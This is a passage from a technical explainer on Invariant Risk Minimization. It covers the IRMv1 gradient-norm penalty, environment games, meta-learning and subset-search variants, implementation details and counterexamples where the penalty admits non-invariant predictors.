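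For IRM, the larger gap is that Φ may be any function of the inputs, and a search over more representations is not necessarily as hard as a search over subsets. The question of existence becomes easy once Φ can be any linear combination of the inputs. If one such combination is the only feature, it has a best multiplier in each of the two environments. Reversing the sign of the feature reverses both multipliers, and so the difference between them. If we rotate the feature gradually into its negative, the difference must therefore pass through zero, and at that point one multiplier is best in both environments. As long as the two vectors of covariances with Y are not proportional, we can choose the rotation so that this shared multiplier is not zero.

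This argument also applies to the problems built from 3SAT formulas with two or more clauses, so they always have a nonzero invariant combination, even when the formula has no solution and no subset of the inputs is invariant. The combination may be a poor predictor, and it may not stay invariant in a third environment. Finding the invariant combination with the lowest risk is a different task, and the theorem does not establish how hard that is, or how hard the problem is when Φ is a deep network. The main reasons to think exact IRM is hard for images are therefore its nested searches and non-convex constraints.

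### A game between environments

Arjovsky and colleagues avoided these difficulties by replacing the constraints with the gradient penalty of IRMv1. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, tried to satisfy the constraints more directly. They give each environment its own classifier and predict with the average of them all. Training becomes a game in which each environment is a player that tries to lower its own risk and can change only its own classifier. The game is at a *Nash equilibrium* when no player can lower its risk by changing its classifier alone.

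They prove that the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, as they are for linear classifiers. To see why, suppose that some classifier w′ had a lower risk in one environment than the current average. Whatever the other players had chosen, that environment's player could choose a classifier that made the new average exactly w′, so the original state was not an equilibrium.

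This result describes the equilibria but does not give a way to reach one. Ahuja and colleagues let the players take turns improving their classifiers, which is not guaranteed to converge in this game. On a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75%. Training on one environment reduced the ensemble's reliance on colour, and training on the other restored it. The researchers stopped training when accuracy fell below a threshold they had chosen by looking at the accuracy plot. This rule selects the state that relies less on colour, so the results cannot be attributed to the equilibrium theorem alone. On Colored MNIST, the version with a fixed Φ reached 59.9% test accuracy, against 62.8% for IRMv1 and a ceiling of 75%. Its results varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points against 9.6 for IRMv1.

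Fixing Φ so that it keeps the whole input also undermines the equivalence. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020) show in *Linear Regression Games* that the linear game with two environments then has an equilibrium only if both environments have the same least-squares solution. Ordinary training would also find that shared solution. The regression example has no equilibrium because its environments have different solutions.

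To guarantee that an equilibrium exists, they limit the size of each player's coefficients. Suppose the coefficient on an unstable feature should be 0.6 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. One player pushes the shared coefficient up and the other pushes it down until the first player reaches its limit, and the shared coefficient settles at 0.2. If the two values have opposite signs, it settles at 0. The researchers prove that taking turns reaches this equilibrium in a limited number of steps, but they assume each feature with a varying coefficient is uncorrelated with all the others. When the signs agree, the result is also not exactly invariant, because the smaller coefficient remains.

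The table shows their test with one cause and one effect of Y. This case falls outside the assumptions of their comparison with ERM. The ideal coefficients are 1 for the cause and 0 for the effect.

| Method | Coefficient on the cause | Coefficient on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Game without limits | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Game with limits | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| IRMv1 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0 | 0 |

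*An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023) describes another design with one classifier per environment, all required to be identical. The outer problem encourages but does not require each classifier to be optimal in its own environment, by pushing its gradient there towards zero.

### Learning from one environment, testing on another

*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) approximates the inner search with a step of training. The method updates the current network with a gradient step on one environment, then measures the updated network's loss on the others. It adjusts the original network to reduce those losses, accounting for how the adjustment would change the step. If the step strengthens a rule that works less well elsewhere, this shows up in the losses. A second term penalises their standard deviation.

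This method reached 70.4% accuracy on the Colored MNIST test environment, against 66.9% for IRMv1 in the same experiments. Removing the standard-deviation term lowered accuracy to 64.2%, and using the same environment for the step and the measurement lowered it to 13.6%. When the researchers added a second unstable feature, a small patch whose position and size also predicted the label, the method's accuracy was 54.5%, which is higher than IRMv1's 13.4% but still close to chance.

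Bae and colleagues argue that their method solves the bi-level problem without simplifying it. That is too strong, since a gradient step is not a full minimisation. For a small step of size α, the loss on environment j after a step on environment i is approximately

Rʲ(θ) − α ∇Rⁱ(θ) · ∇Rʲ(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The method thus minimises ordinary risk while rewarding gradients that point the same way in different environments. This is a preference for agreement, and no theorem shows that it leads to an invariant predictor.

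### Searching over subsets

The strongest statistical guarantees come from methods that return to choosing whole variables. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to the risk of a predictor g that uses a set S of inputs. For each environment, a second model uses only the inputs in S to predict g's errors. If this model is flexible enough, the penalty for each environment equals half the average squared difference between g and the best predictor from S in that environment. The total penalty is then zero exactly when g is the best predictor from S in every environment.

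Minimising the penalised risk provably recovers the invariant predictor as data accumulate, and two environments can be enough. The penalty must be large enough, and any set of inputs that would bias the predictor must give different predictions in different environments. But the guarantee holds only for the global minimum, and the direct way to find it is to try every subset of inputs. This is feasible with 15 inputs but not with 70, which have about 10²¹ subsets.

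For larger problems, Gu and colleagues (2025) give each input a random on-off switch and learn the probability that it is on. A smooth approximation, the Gumbel approximation, lets gradient descent adjust these probabilities, and the switches move closer to fully on or fully off as training proceeds. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this process is not guaranteed to find the global minimum.

The method nevertheless worked well in simulations with 70 inputs and two environments. With 1,000 examples per environment, the squared error of the coefficients was about 0.01, compared with about 1.5 for least squares on the pooled data. Training was unstable, so the researchers added a final step that refitted the regression using only the inputs whose switches were almost certainly on. With 5,000 examples, the result was close to that of a regression given the correct variables in advance.

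The method also succeeded on measurements from a physical device in which light passes through two rotating polarisers. A neural-network version identified the five direct causes of a sensor's reading from eleven candidate variables, while a nonlinear form of invariant causal prediction selected none. These results don't contradict the hardness theorem, which concerns the worst case. They also depend on the inputs being meaningful variables, unlike pixels.

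## How does the gradient-norm penalty replace the exact constraint?

IRMv1 replaces the search for each environment's best classifier with one derivative per environment. It treats the output of Φ as the prediction itself, multiplies that output by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and penalises the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

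If the loss is convex and the derivative is zero, no rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk in that environment. This condition is much easier to check than the exact constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues derive the penalty for linear classifiers under squared error, then extend it to other losses and to neural networks.

### From a constraint to a penalty

They begin by moving the constraint into the objective:

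L(Φ, w) = Σₑ [ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ].

Here D measures how far w is from being the best classifier on Φ in environment e, and λ is the weight on this penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. Unlike the constraint, which is either met or violated, a penalty can fall gradually as w gets closer to being the best classifier, but only if D changes smoothly with Φ and w.

Suppose the loss is squared error and the classifier is linear. For each environment e, let Mᵉ be the matrix of average products of the features with each other, and uᵉ the vector of their average products with Y. If Mᵉ is invertible, the best classifier in that environment is wᵉ = (Mᵉ)⁻¹uᵉ, so an obvious choice for D is the squared distance ‖w − wᵉ‖².

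This choice fails on the regression example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Take the two features X₁ and cX₂, so that c controls how much of the unstable input the representation keeps, and set w = (1, 0), which predicts from X₁ alone. The right representation has c = 0. For any other c, the best classifier must undo the scaling of X₂, so its second coefficient is σ²/((σ² + 1)c), which grows without bound as c approaches zero. The squared distance is

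(σ²/(σ² + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

At c = 0, the second feature is always zero, w = (1, 0) is a best classifier, and the distance drops to 0. The penalty is therefore zero at the right answer but very large just beside it. Gradient descent would move c away from zero, because the penalty falls as c grows. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero for large c. By their own formula it falls only to about 1.73 for the two training environments together, but gradient descent would still move c in the wrong direction.

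Limiting the size of the classifier's coefficients does not help much. With σ² = 10, adding a small ridge term (0.01 times the squared coefficients) to the squared error makes the distance penalty continuous. But the penalty still climbs from almost 0 at c = 0 to about 228 at c = 0.03 before falling again, so a minimisation algorithm that starts beyond that peak moves away from c = 0.

### Measuring the violation of the normal equations

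The trouble comes from inverting Mᵉ. The best classifier satisfies Mᵉw = uᵉ, a set of equations known as the *normal equations*, and we can measure how badly w violates them without solving them:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖Mᵉw − uᵉ‖².

This penalty is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the regression example with w = (1, 0), the violation is (0, −cσ²), so the penalty is c²σ⁴. The table sums each penalty over the environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

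| c | Squared distance to the best classifiers | Squared violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | about 17,300 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 175 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 50,000 |

The new penalty is a parabola in c with its minimum at the correct value. It measures Mᵉw − uᵉ, which equals Mᵉ(w − wᵉ) whenever Mᵉ is invertible, so it is closely related to the earlier measure, w − wᵉ. Because of the factor Mᵉ, an error in a coefficient adds little to the penalty if its feature has very small values. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the penalty is still not convex for general Φ.

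### Why the classifier has to be fixed

Giving tiny features less weight removes the discontinuity, but it also makes the penalty depend on how the features are scaled. If we multiply the features Φ by γ and divide the classifier w by γ, the predictions and the risk stay the same, but the violation of the normal equations is multiplied by γ and the penalty by γ². With γ = 0.1, any predictor's penalty becomes a hundred times smaller. An algorithm free to change both Φ and w could therefore drive the penalty towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant.

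Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w and training only Φ. This loses nothing in principle, because a sufficiently flexible Φ can absorb any invertible change to its features. We can therefore replace any nonzero linear classifier with any other nonzero one and adjust Φ to keep the predictions the same. With w fixed, shrinking the features also shrinks the predictions, which changes the risk. The problem is now to find a representation for which one classifier, chosen in advance, is best in every environment.

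### Reducing the classifier to the number 1

If any nonzero vector can serve as w, we can choose (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every feature except the first. A representation with one useful feature is enough to test for invariance because of the condition given earlier for an invariant linear predictor v·x, that v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every training environment. This condition depends only on v, not on how we divide v between Φ and w.

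By the same theorem, the possible divisions are those in which Φ discards the direction of every environment's gradient ∇Rᵉ(v) and keeps all of v. Suppose there are three inputs, v uses only the first, and every gradient points along the third. Φ can then keep the first input alone, or the first and the second. Both give the same predictor, so the search can use the smallest version, with a single feature v·x and a classifier equal to 1.

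In this version, the penalty depends on the product v · ∇Rᵉ(v), which is the derivative of Rᵉ(wv) with respect to the number w, at w = 1. The derivative is negative if scaling all the predictions up would lower the risk in environment e, and positive if scaling them down would.

The code that Arjovsky and colleagues released for their regression simulations instead fixes the classifier as a vector of ones and penalises the derivative with respect to each entry, so it checks each feature separately. By the theorem, both versions allow the same linear predictors, although their penalties differ away from the solutions.

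### Other losses

For squared error, the violation of the normal equations is half the gradient of the risk with respect to w, so the penalty is the squared norm of that gradient up to a constant factor. Any differentiable loss has a gradient, so the same penalty can be used for other losses, which gives the general form at the start of the section. If the network has several outputs, as in multiclass classification, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all of them by the same dummy number.

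Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss. For two classes, the network outputs a score f, known as a *logit*, which a fixed function converts to a probability p, and the label y is 0 or 1. The derivative at w = 1 is then

E[f · (p − y)].

In the earlier example, a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness when the true rate is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another. We can assume its errors are symmetric, so that patients given a 0.1 probability have true rates of 15% and 5%. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2, so the derivative is about 2.2 × 0.05 = 0.11 in the first hospital and −0.11 in the second. The classifier is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, and no single rescaling of its scores corrects both.

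A theorem supports this replacement only in the linear case. For a neural network, a zero derivative means that rescaling the outputs would not reduce the risk, but some other transformation might, so the penalty can be zero for predictors that are not invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to exclude many such cases. For instance, a predictor that always outputs 0 has zero penalty in every environment, but its risk is high.

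### The penalty in the two-bit model

We can calculate what IRMv1 does at each value of λ in the two-bit model with the training environments of Colored MNIST. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative for a predictor f is E[f² − fY].

For f = c·shape, the derivative is c² − 0.5c in both environments. It is zero at c = 0.5, so the predictor 0.5·shape has no penalty. For f = c·colour, the derivatives are c² − 0.8c and c² − 0.6c, which are zero at c = 0.8 and c = 0.6 respectively. Only c = 0 makes both zero.

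The colour predictor nevertheless has a very small penalty if c lies between its two roots. At c = 0.7 the derivatives are −0.07 and 0.07, and their squares sum to 0.0098. The total risk over the two environments is 0.51, against 0.75 for the shape predictor. The shape predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only if 0.0098λ exceeds the difference of 0.24, so λ must be above about 24.5.

ERM's predictor, which puts a weight of 0.29 on shape and 0.60 on colour, is a stronger competitor to the shape predictor than colour alone. It has a lower total risk, 0.436, and derivatives of only −0.042 and 0.042, so the shape predictor achieves a lower penalised objective only when λ exceeds about 87. The penalty is small for both the colour predictor and ERM's because the training environments are similar and squaring the small derivatives makes them much smaller.

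To find the predictor that IRMv1 prefers at each λ, let f = a·shape + b·colour and write t for 1 − 2β, which is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. The derivative is

a² + b² + tab − 0.5a − tb.

The derivative is zero in both environments only if the terms containing t cancel, which requires b = 0 or a = 1. If a = 1, the derivative equals 0.5 + b², which is never zero. The shape predictor and the zero predictor are therefore the only predictors of this form with no penalty. (With label noise below about 15%, the terms containing t cancel at a smaller value of a, and some solutions use colour.) Minimising the whole objective gives the following results.

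| λ | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Total training risk | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 25 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 75% |

Test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75% at a λ of about 40, where the weight on shape exceeds the weight on colour and so determines the sign of the prediction. The test loss improves much more slowly. At λ = 100, shape determines the sign of every prediction, but the test loss is still above 0.5, the loss from always predicting 0. A model can therefore have good accuracy while still relying substantially on the unstable feature.

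### Why some of the unstable feature remains

For large λ, the weight on colour in this example is about 105/λ. It never reaches zero at a finite λ, because a small enough weight always reduces the risk by more than it adds to the penalty term. Near the shape predictor, the reduction in risk is proportional to the weight, while the penalty grows with its square.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find the same pattern in a simple two-layer model, where a feature's influence is the product of two trained weights. They use a method from the physics of phase transitions to classify penalties by the lowest power of the weights that appears when the weights are small. A penalty that begins at second order can remove a feature completely once λ passes a threshold, while one that begins at fourth order shrinks the feature's influence roughly in proportion to 1/λ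 and leaves a remainder. The IRMv1 penalty begins at fourth order because it depends on the square of the predictor's influence, which is a product of two weights.

The penalty can also be read as a form of *total variation*, which measures how much a function changes over a region by integrating the size of its gradient. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) identifies IRMv1 with the version that integrates the squared gradient, and proposes a model that uses the unsquared size. One argument for the change is that it allows a wider class of risks and feature extractors.

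In the two-bit model, squaring the derivatives weakens the penalty near the shape predictor. If we replaced each squared derivative with its absolute value, the penalty there would be proportional to the weight on colour, as the reduction in risk is, and any λ above about 10.5 would remove colour entirely. However, the penalty would then have a sharp corner at the solution, which plain gradient descent handles less well than a smooth penalty.

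The total-variation reading does not determine how large λ should be. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) adjust λ during training. One part of the procedure lowers the combined objective, while an opposing part strengthens the penalty. They report better results than with the original total-variation model in most of their experiments.

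### How an implementation works

Each training step needs only one pass of the network over a batch from each environment, plus some additional differentiation:

```
for each training step:
    weight = 1 during the warm-up, λ afterwards
    for each environment e:
        f = network outputs on a shuffled batch from e
        risk[e] = average loss(f, y)
        w = 1        (dummy number, never updated)
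        g1 = derivative of average loss(w·f, y) in w, first half of batch
        g2 = the same derivative, second half of batch
        penalty[e] = g1 · g2
    total = average risk + weight · average penalty
    if weight > 1: divide total by weight
    update the network to reduce total
```

The penalty is built from a derivative, and the update differentiates the penalty again with respect to the network's parameters. The software must therefore record how it computed g1 and g2, which common deep-learning libraries have an option to do.

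The dummy number is separate from the last layer of the network, though the two are easy to confuse. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification with the language model BERT, trains an ordinary final layer on top of BERT's features and counts it as part of Φ. The dummy number multiplies that layer's output and never changes, but the penalty's gradient passes through it and updates the final layer.

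### Two halves of a batch

Splitting the batch in two avoids a bias in the penalty estimate. Suppose the true derivative in an environment is G, and a batch gives an estimate g that is correct on average but has variance V. The average of g² is then G² + V, so squaring the estimate overstates the penalty by V on average. If the two parts of the batch contain independent examples and give estimates g1 and g2, the average of g1 × g2 is exactly G².

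For the shape predictor in the two-bit model, G is zero and V is 0.1875 divided by the number of examples. A batch of 100 would give an average squared estimate of about 0.0019, although the true penalty is zero. Multiplying the gradient estimates from two halves of the batch avoids this bias, but the product is noisy and can be negative.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe the estimate in terms of two random mini-batches, and their short code example splits one shuffled batch into even-numbered and odd-numbered examples. *Trainer IRM*, from the documentation of the DomainLab software library, also splits a single mini-batch in two, as does *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which uses IRMv1 as a baseline in a search for directions that represent concepts inside large language models. The released code for Colored MNIST instead squares the derivative directly, but the bias is much smaller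 than it would be with a small batch because the code processes all 25,000 images of each training environment at every step.

### Starting with ordinary training

A large λ from the first step can trap the model near the zero predictor. For f = c·shape in the two-bit model, the objective is

c² − c + 1 + 2λ(c² − 0.5c)²,

and its derivative factorises into 2(c − 0.5)(1 − λc + 4λc²). When λ exceeds 16, the second factor has two roots. The smaller is a local minimum at about c = 1/λ, and the larger is the top of a barrier close to c = 0.25. With λ = 10,000 the objective is about 1 at the local minimum and rises to about 79 at the barrier, before falling to 0.75 at c = 0.5. Gradient descent that starts near zero, as many networks do, stays near zero.

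The barrier exists because a small multiple of a useful feature is never the best multiple, so the first steps towards any useful feature, including a stable one, raise the penalty. Training first with little or no penalty gets past this barrier. In the two-bit model, the ERM predictor already lies on a curve where the derivatives in the two environments are equal and opposite. Moving along this curve towards shape steadily reduces both derivatives in size, so when the penalty is turned on, a downhill path leads from the ERM predictor to the shape predictor.

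*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction, reports that too heavy a penalty made the model collapse to a constant output with 50% accuracy. After a comparison with the official code, it concludes that the important thing is to start training as ERM.

By default, the released Colored MNIST code keeps the penalty weight at 1 for the first 100 updates, then raises it to 10,000 at once. The reproduction's author describes the initial weight as 0. The difference between 0 and 1 hardly matters in the two-bit model, because ERM's predictor has a total penalty of only 0.0036 there, compared with a total risk of 0.436. Later experiments built on this code ran for 501 updates and used a weight of about 191,000 after the first 190.

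The short example in the original paper has no warm-up, although its λ is effectively 100,000. It trains a linear predictor on a version of the regression example and initialises every coefficient to 1, which keeps the predictor well away from zero.

### Rescaling the loss

When λ jumps from 1 to 10,000, the gradients can become thousands of times larger, and a learning rate that suited the warm-up may make training unstable. The Colored MNIST code therefore divides the whole loss by λ after the jump. This keeps the minimum in the same place and gives the penalty a weight of 1 and the risk a weight of 0.0001. The code's weight decay, a term that discourages large parameters, is part of the same loss, so it shrinks by the same factor. The paper's short example similarly multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled.

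Optimisers such as Adam, which the Colored MNIST code uses, keep running averages of past gradients, and after λ jumps these averages still reflect the old objective. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* discards them by reinitialising the optimiser when it raises λ from 1 to its chosen value.

Values of λ from different experiments are hard to compare. If we multiply the loss by a constant k, the risk grows by k but the squared derivative grows by k², so we have to divide λ by k to keep the same trade-off. In the two-bit model, using the full squared error instead of half of it would lower the threshold from 24.5 to 12.2. The threshold also depends on how much the environments differ. If colour disagreed with the label 5% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other, the derivatives at c = 0.7 would double to −0.14 and 0.14. The total risk would remain 0.51, and the threshold would fall to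 about 6.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tried penalty weights (λ) of 50, 75, 100 and 125, far below the default for Colored MNIST, and trained each model for 25,000 steps. Its penalty was not necessarily weaker in effect, because the data, network and length of training also differed. In practice, people choose λ by trying several values, which raises the problem of which data to use to compare them.

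## Which predictors pass the penalty without being invariant?

The IRMv1 penalty tests only whether rescaling a model's outputs would lower its risk. As λ grows without bound, IRMv1 becomes *scalar IRM*, which minimises the total risk among predictors that no rescaling can improve in any training environment. Every predictor that satisfies exact IRM also passes this test. If rescaling the outputs of w∘Φ lowered the risk in one environment, the rescaled classifier would beat w on the same features there, so w would not be optimal.

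A predictor can pass the penalty without being invariant, because changes other than rescaling may still improve it. Kamath and colleagues show that scalar IRM can select such a predictor even in the two-bit model, and that this predictor does worse in a new environment than one found by ordinary training. Replacing the single multiplier with a linear classifier on many features does not help, since they prove that both allow exactly the same predictors.

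### Errors that cancel

In their counterexample, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time (α = 0.1), and colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is therefore the more reliable feature in both, unlike in Colored MNIST. Let a be the output when shape and colour both point to +1, and b the output when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. Reversing both inputs reverses the sign of the output. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is

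(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² − (0.9 − β)a − (β − 0.1)b.

This expression is linear in β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. The terms containing β must then cancel, which requires

(a − b)(1 − 0.8(a + b)) = 0.

One possibility is a = b, which means that the predictor ignores colour. The remaining terms then give a = 0 or a = 0.8, the two predictors that exact IRM also allows. The other possibility is a + b = 1.25. Substituting b = 1.25 − a into the remaining terms gives

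a² − 1.25a + 0.28125 = 0,

with roots 0.956 and 0.294. Two further predictors therefore pass, and both use colour. Scalar IRM selects the one with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, because it has the lowest training loss of the four.

| Method | a | b | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
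| Scalar IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues report a loss of 0.28 for ERM at β = 0.9, but the outputs they list for it give 0.30. When the colour link reverses, scalar IRM has twice the loss of exact IRM and is also worse than ERM. Accuracy does not reveal this failure, because the sign of every prediction follows shape for all three predictors, making each right 90% of the time in every environment.

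The false predictor passes because its errors for the two kinds of input cancel. The next table compares its outputs with the true average label among inputs where shape points to +1.

| | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees with shape |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the false predictor | 0.956 | 0.294 |
| True average, β = 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| True average, β = 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| True average, β = 0.9 | 0 | 0.976 |

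The predictor's output is too high when colour agrees and too low when it disagrees. Scaling all outputs down would reduce the first error and increase the second by the same amount, so no rescaling helps. A classifier that could adjust the two outputs separately would improve the predictor, and the adjustments would have to differ between environments. Exact IRM allows such classifiers and therefore rejects this predictor.

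### More environments and a larger penalty

Adding training environments does not necessarily help. The false predictor's loss is about 0.085 + 0.331β, which is below the shape predictor's 0.18 when β is less than about 0.288. Kamath and colleagues put the limit at 0.28. The false predictor has the lower loss in every environment below this limit, so adding any number of them still leaves it with the lower loss overall.

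The weight on colour, which is half the difference between a and b, is 0.25 for ERM and 0.33 for scalar IRM. Kamath and colleagues solved IRMv1 at a range of penalty weights and found that reliance on colour rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.33 as λ increases. A practitioner who raised λ to reduce colour's influence would therefore strengthen it. The change is slow because ERM's derivatives are only about 0.0013 and −0.0013. The false predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than ERM's predictor only when λ exceeds about 1,900.

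### Why Colored MNIST hides the problem

Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out when these false solutions exist, and Kamath and colleagues include his derivation. For a general α, the weight on shape in a false solution is 1/(2(1 − 2α)), and the weight on colour is

±√(½ − 1/(4(1 − 2α)²)).

The quantity under the root is positive only if (1 − 2α)² > ½, or equivalently α(1 − α) < 1/8, which requires α to be below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. At the boundary, the false solutions merge with the shape predictor. Colored MNIST has no false solutions of this kind, because α = 0.25 and α(1 − α) is 0.1875. Arjovsky and colleagues added this label noise to make colour more predictive than shape in training, and it incidentally removes the false solutions.

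Bottou's cutoff applies to predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically. Without that restriction, the safe range is smaller. If α = 0.2 and β is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments, a predictor can pass the test with outputs of 0.77 and 0.55 when shape points to +1, and −0.55 and −0.43 when it points to −1. Its average training loss is 0.318, slightly below the shape predictor's 0.320, so scalar IRM does not select the shape predictor here either. At α = 0.25, the value used in Colored MNIST, asymmetric predictors still pass, but the shape predictor has the lowest loss of all those that pass, whatever the values of β. This value is at the edge of the region where that result is guaranteed.

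The problem occurs with logistic loss as well as squared error. Kamath and colleagues find a similar false predictor for α = 0.05 and training β values of 0.1 and 0.2, and report that such cases arise for any α below 0.077.

### The same failure in neural networks

These calculations assume that training finds the best possible predictor, but training a neural network may not find it. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained networks on coloured digits with the error rates of the counterexample. They used the small fully connected architecture from the original Colored MNIST experiments and repeated each experiment 100 times with random training settings.

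With squared loss and the original error rates, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the counterexample's error rates, the two methods performed about the same. When the researchers picked the network with the lowest training objective for each method, both had a test loss close to that of always predicting 0. IRMv1 lost its advantage but did not do worse than ERM, whereas with the exact solutions it would. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the digit and the colour in separate branches, particularly when the researchers made colour the stable feature instead of the digit. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

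Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain why tuning λ cannot solve the problem. Their example uses α = 0.1 and training values of β of 0.11 and 0.4. The false predictor and the shape predictor both have zero penalty, but the false predictor has a lower training risk, so it has the lower objective for every λ. A repair therefore has to change the penalty or add another condition.

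### Measuring the penalty as excess risk

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, change how the penalty weights errors in the classifier. For squared error and a linear classifier, they propose a penalty between the two that Arjovsky and colleagues considered, ‖w − wᵉ‖² and ‖Mᵉ(w − wᵉ)‖², where Mᵉ is the *Gram matrix* of average feature products:

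(w − wᵉ)ᵀ Mᵉ (w − wᵉ).

This equals the risk of w in environment e minus the risk of the best linear classifier on the same features, so it has the same units as the risk. The IRMv2 method also replaces the fixed classifier with the best one for the pooled data, which can be computed directly from a formula.

Khezeli and colleagues designed their penalty for a different counterexample, from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In it, a representation keeps only stable features for nearly all training inputs but adds unstable ones for a rare remainder. The rare inputs contribute very little to the average derivative, so the IRMv1 penalty can be made arbitrarily small. Khezeli and colleagues show that the Gram matrix is then nearly singular, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue is close to zero relative to its largest. Up to a constant factor, the IRMv1 penalty lies between their penalty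 multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue and their penalty multiplied by the largest, so it can be tiny even when theirs is not.

The same inequality shows that IRMv2 does not fix the two-bit counterexample. If the Gram matrix is invertible, the two penalties are zero for exactly the same classifiers. When the false predictor's output is the only feature, the Gram matrix is a single positive number and the best multiplier is 1 in both environments, so both penalties are zero.

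Measuring excess risk can also stop gradient descent from finding the right answer. In the regression example with features X₁ and cX₂, the right answer is c = 0. But rescaling a feature by a nonzero constant does not change the predictions a linear classifier can make from it, so the IRMv2 objective has the same value for every nonzero c, and its gradient does not move c towards zero. The IRMv1 penalty does not have this flat region because its classifier is fixed.

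Khezeli and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with enough varied environments, any nonzero linear predictor that satisfies the exact constraint uses only stable features. Their experiments are harder to interpret. On a synthetic classification test modelled on cows and camels, IRMv2 had error rates of 45%, 35% and 23% in the three environments, which they present as a success where all the other methods failed. But an oracle trained on data without the spurious correlation had error rates of 42%, 50% and 42%, hardly different from the failing methods. The oracle should mark the best achievable result, so it is unclear what IRMv2's lower errors measure. On another test, IRMv1 had an error rate of 22% and IRMv2 about 47%.

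### Comparing outputs within each label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, locate the flaw in how IRM connects the environments. Under squared loss, exact IRM requires the average label among inputs with output o to equal o. The environments all have to match the same fixed value, so they must also match each other. Scalar IRM requires only

E[f·Y] = E[f²]

in each environment, and the right-hand side can differ between environments. For the false predictor, both sides equal 0.698 at β = 0.2, 0.665 at β = 0.25 and 0.235 at β = 0.9. The equation holds every time, but it no longer ties one environment to another.

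Their alternative, which they call MRI because it mirrors IRM, compares environments directly. It requires the average output for each label, E[f | Y], to be the same everywhere. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[f·Y] be the same. In the two-bit counterexample, this quantity is

0.8 × (weight on shape) + (1 − 2β) × (weight on colour),

so it is equal in two environments only if the weight on colour is zero. The condition is also linear in the weights. It therefore avoids the separate pieces that make IRM's constraints hard to satisfy, and the zero predictor no longer traps gradient descent. For linear predictors more generally, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every unstable feature if there are more environments than unstable dimensions and the correlations vary enough.

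Huh and Baidya compared IRMv1 and MRI-v1 on coloured digits with α = 0.1, where colour matched the label 100% and 80% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. With an ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often produced networks that output zero for every image. They also tried an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a correction that accumulates while the constraint is violated, so it does not need a very large penalty weight. IRMv1 then reached 91% test accuracy and MRI-v1 90%, but their test losses were 0.47 and 0.29 respectively, so IRMv1 still relied on colour in a way that accuracy again did not show.

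MRI's main limitation is that it requires labels and stable features each to have the same distribution in every environment. When the mix of digits differs between environments, the full MRI condition therefore rejects shape, and so does matching distributions within each label. In the regression example, the variances of X₁ and Y both double between the environments. MRI-v1 then allows only linear rules whose predictions are uncorrelated with Y, and the best of these predicts 0 for every input. IRM's condition still allows the correct rule, Ŷ = X₁.

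### Making the risks equal

Another approach ignores the classifier and compares the losses. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduces REx, which tries to make the risk the same in all training environments while keeping it low. One version, V-REx, minimises

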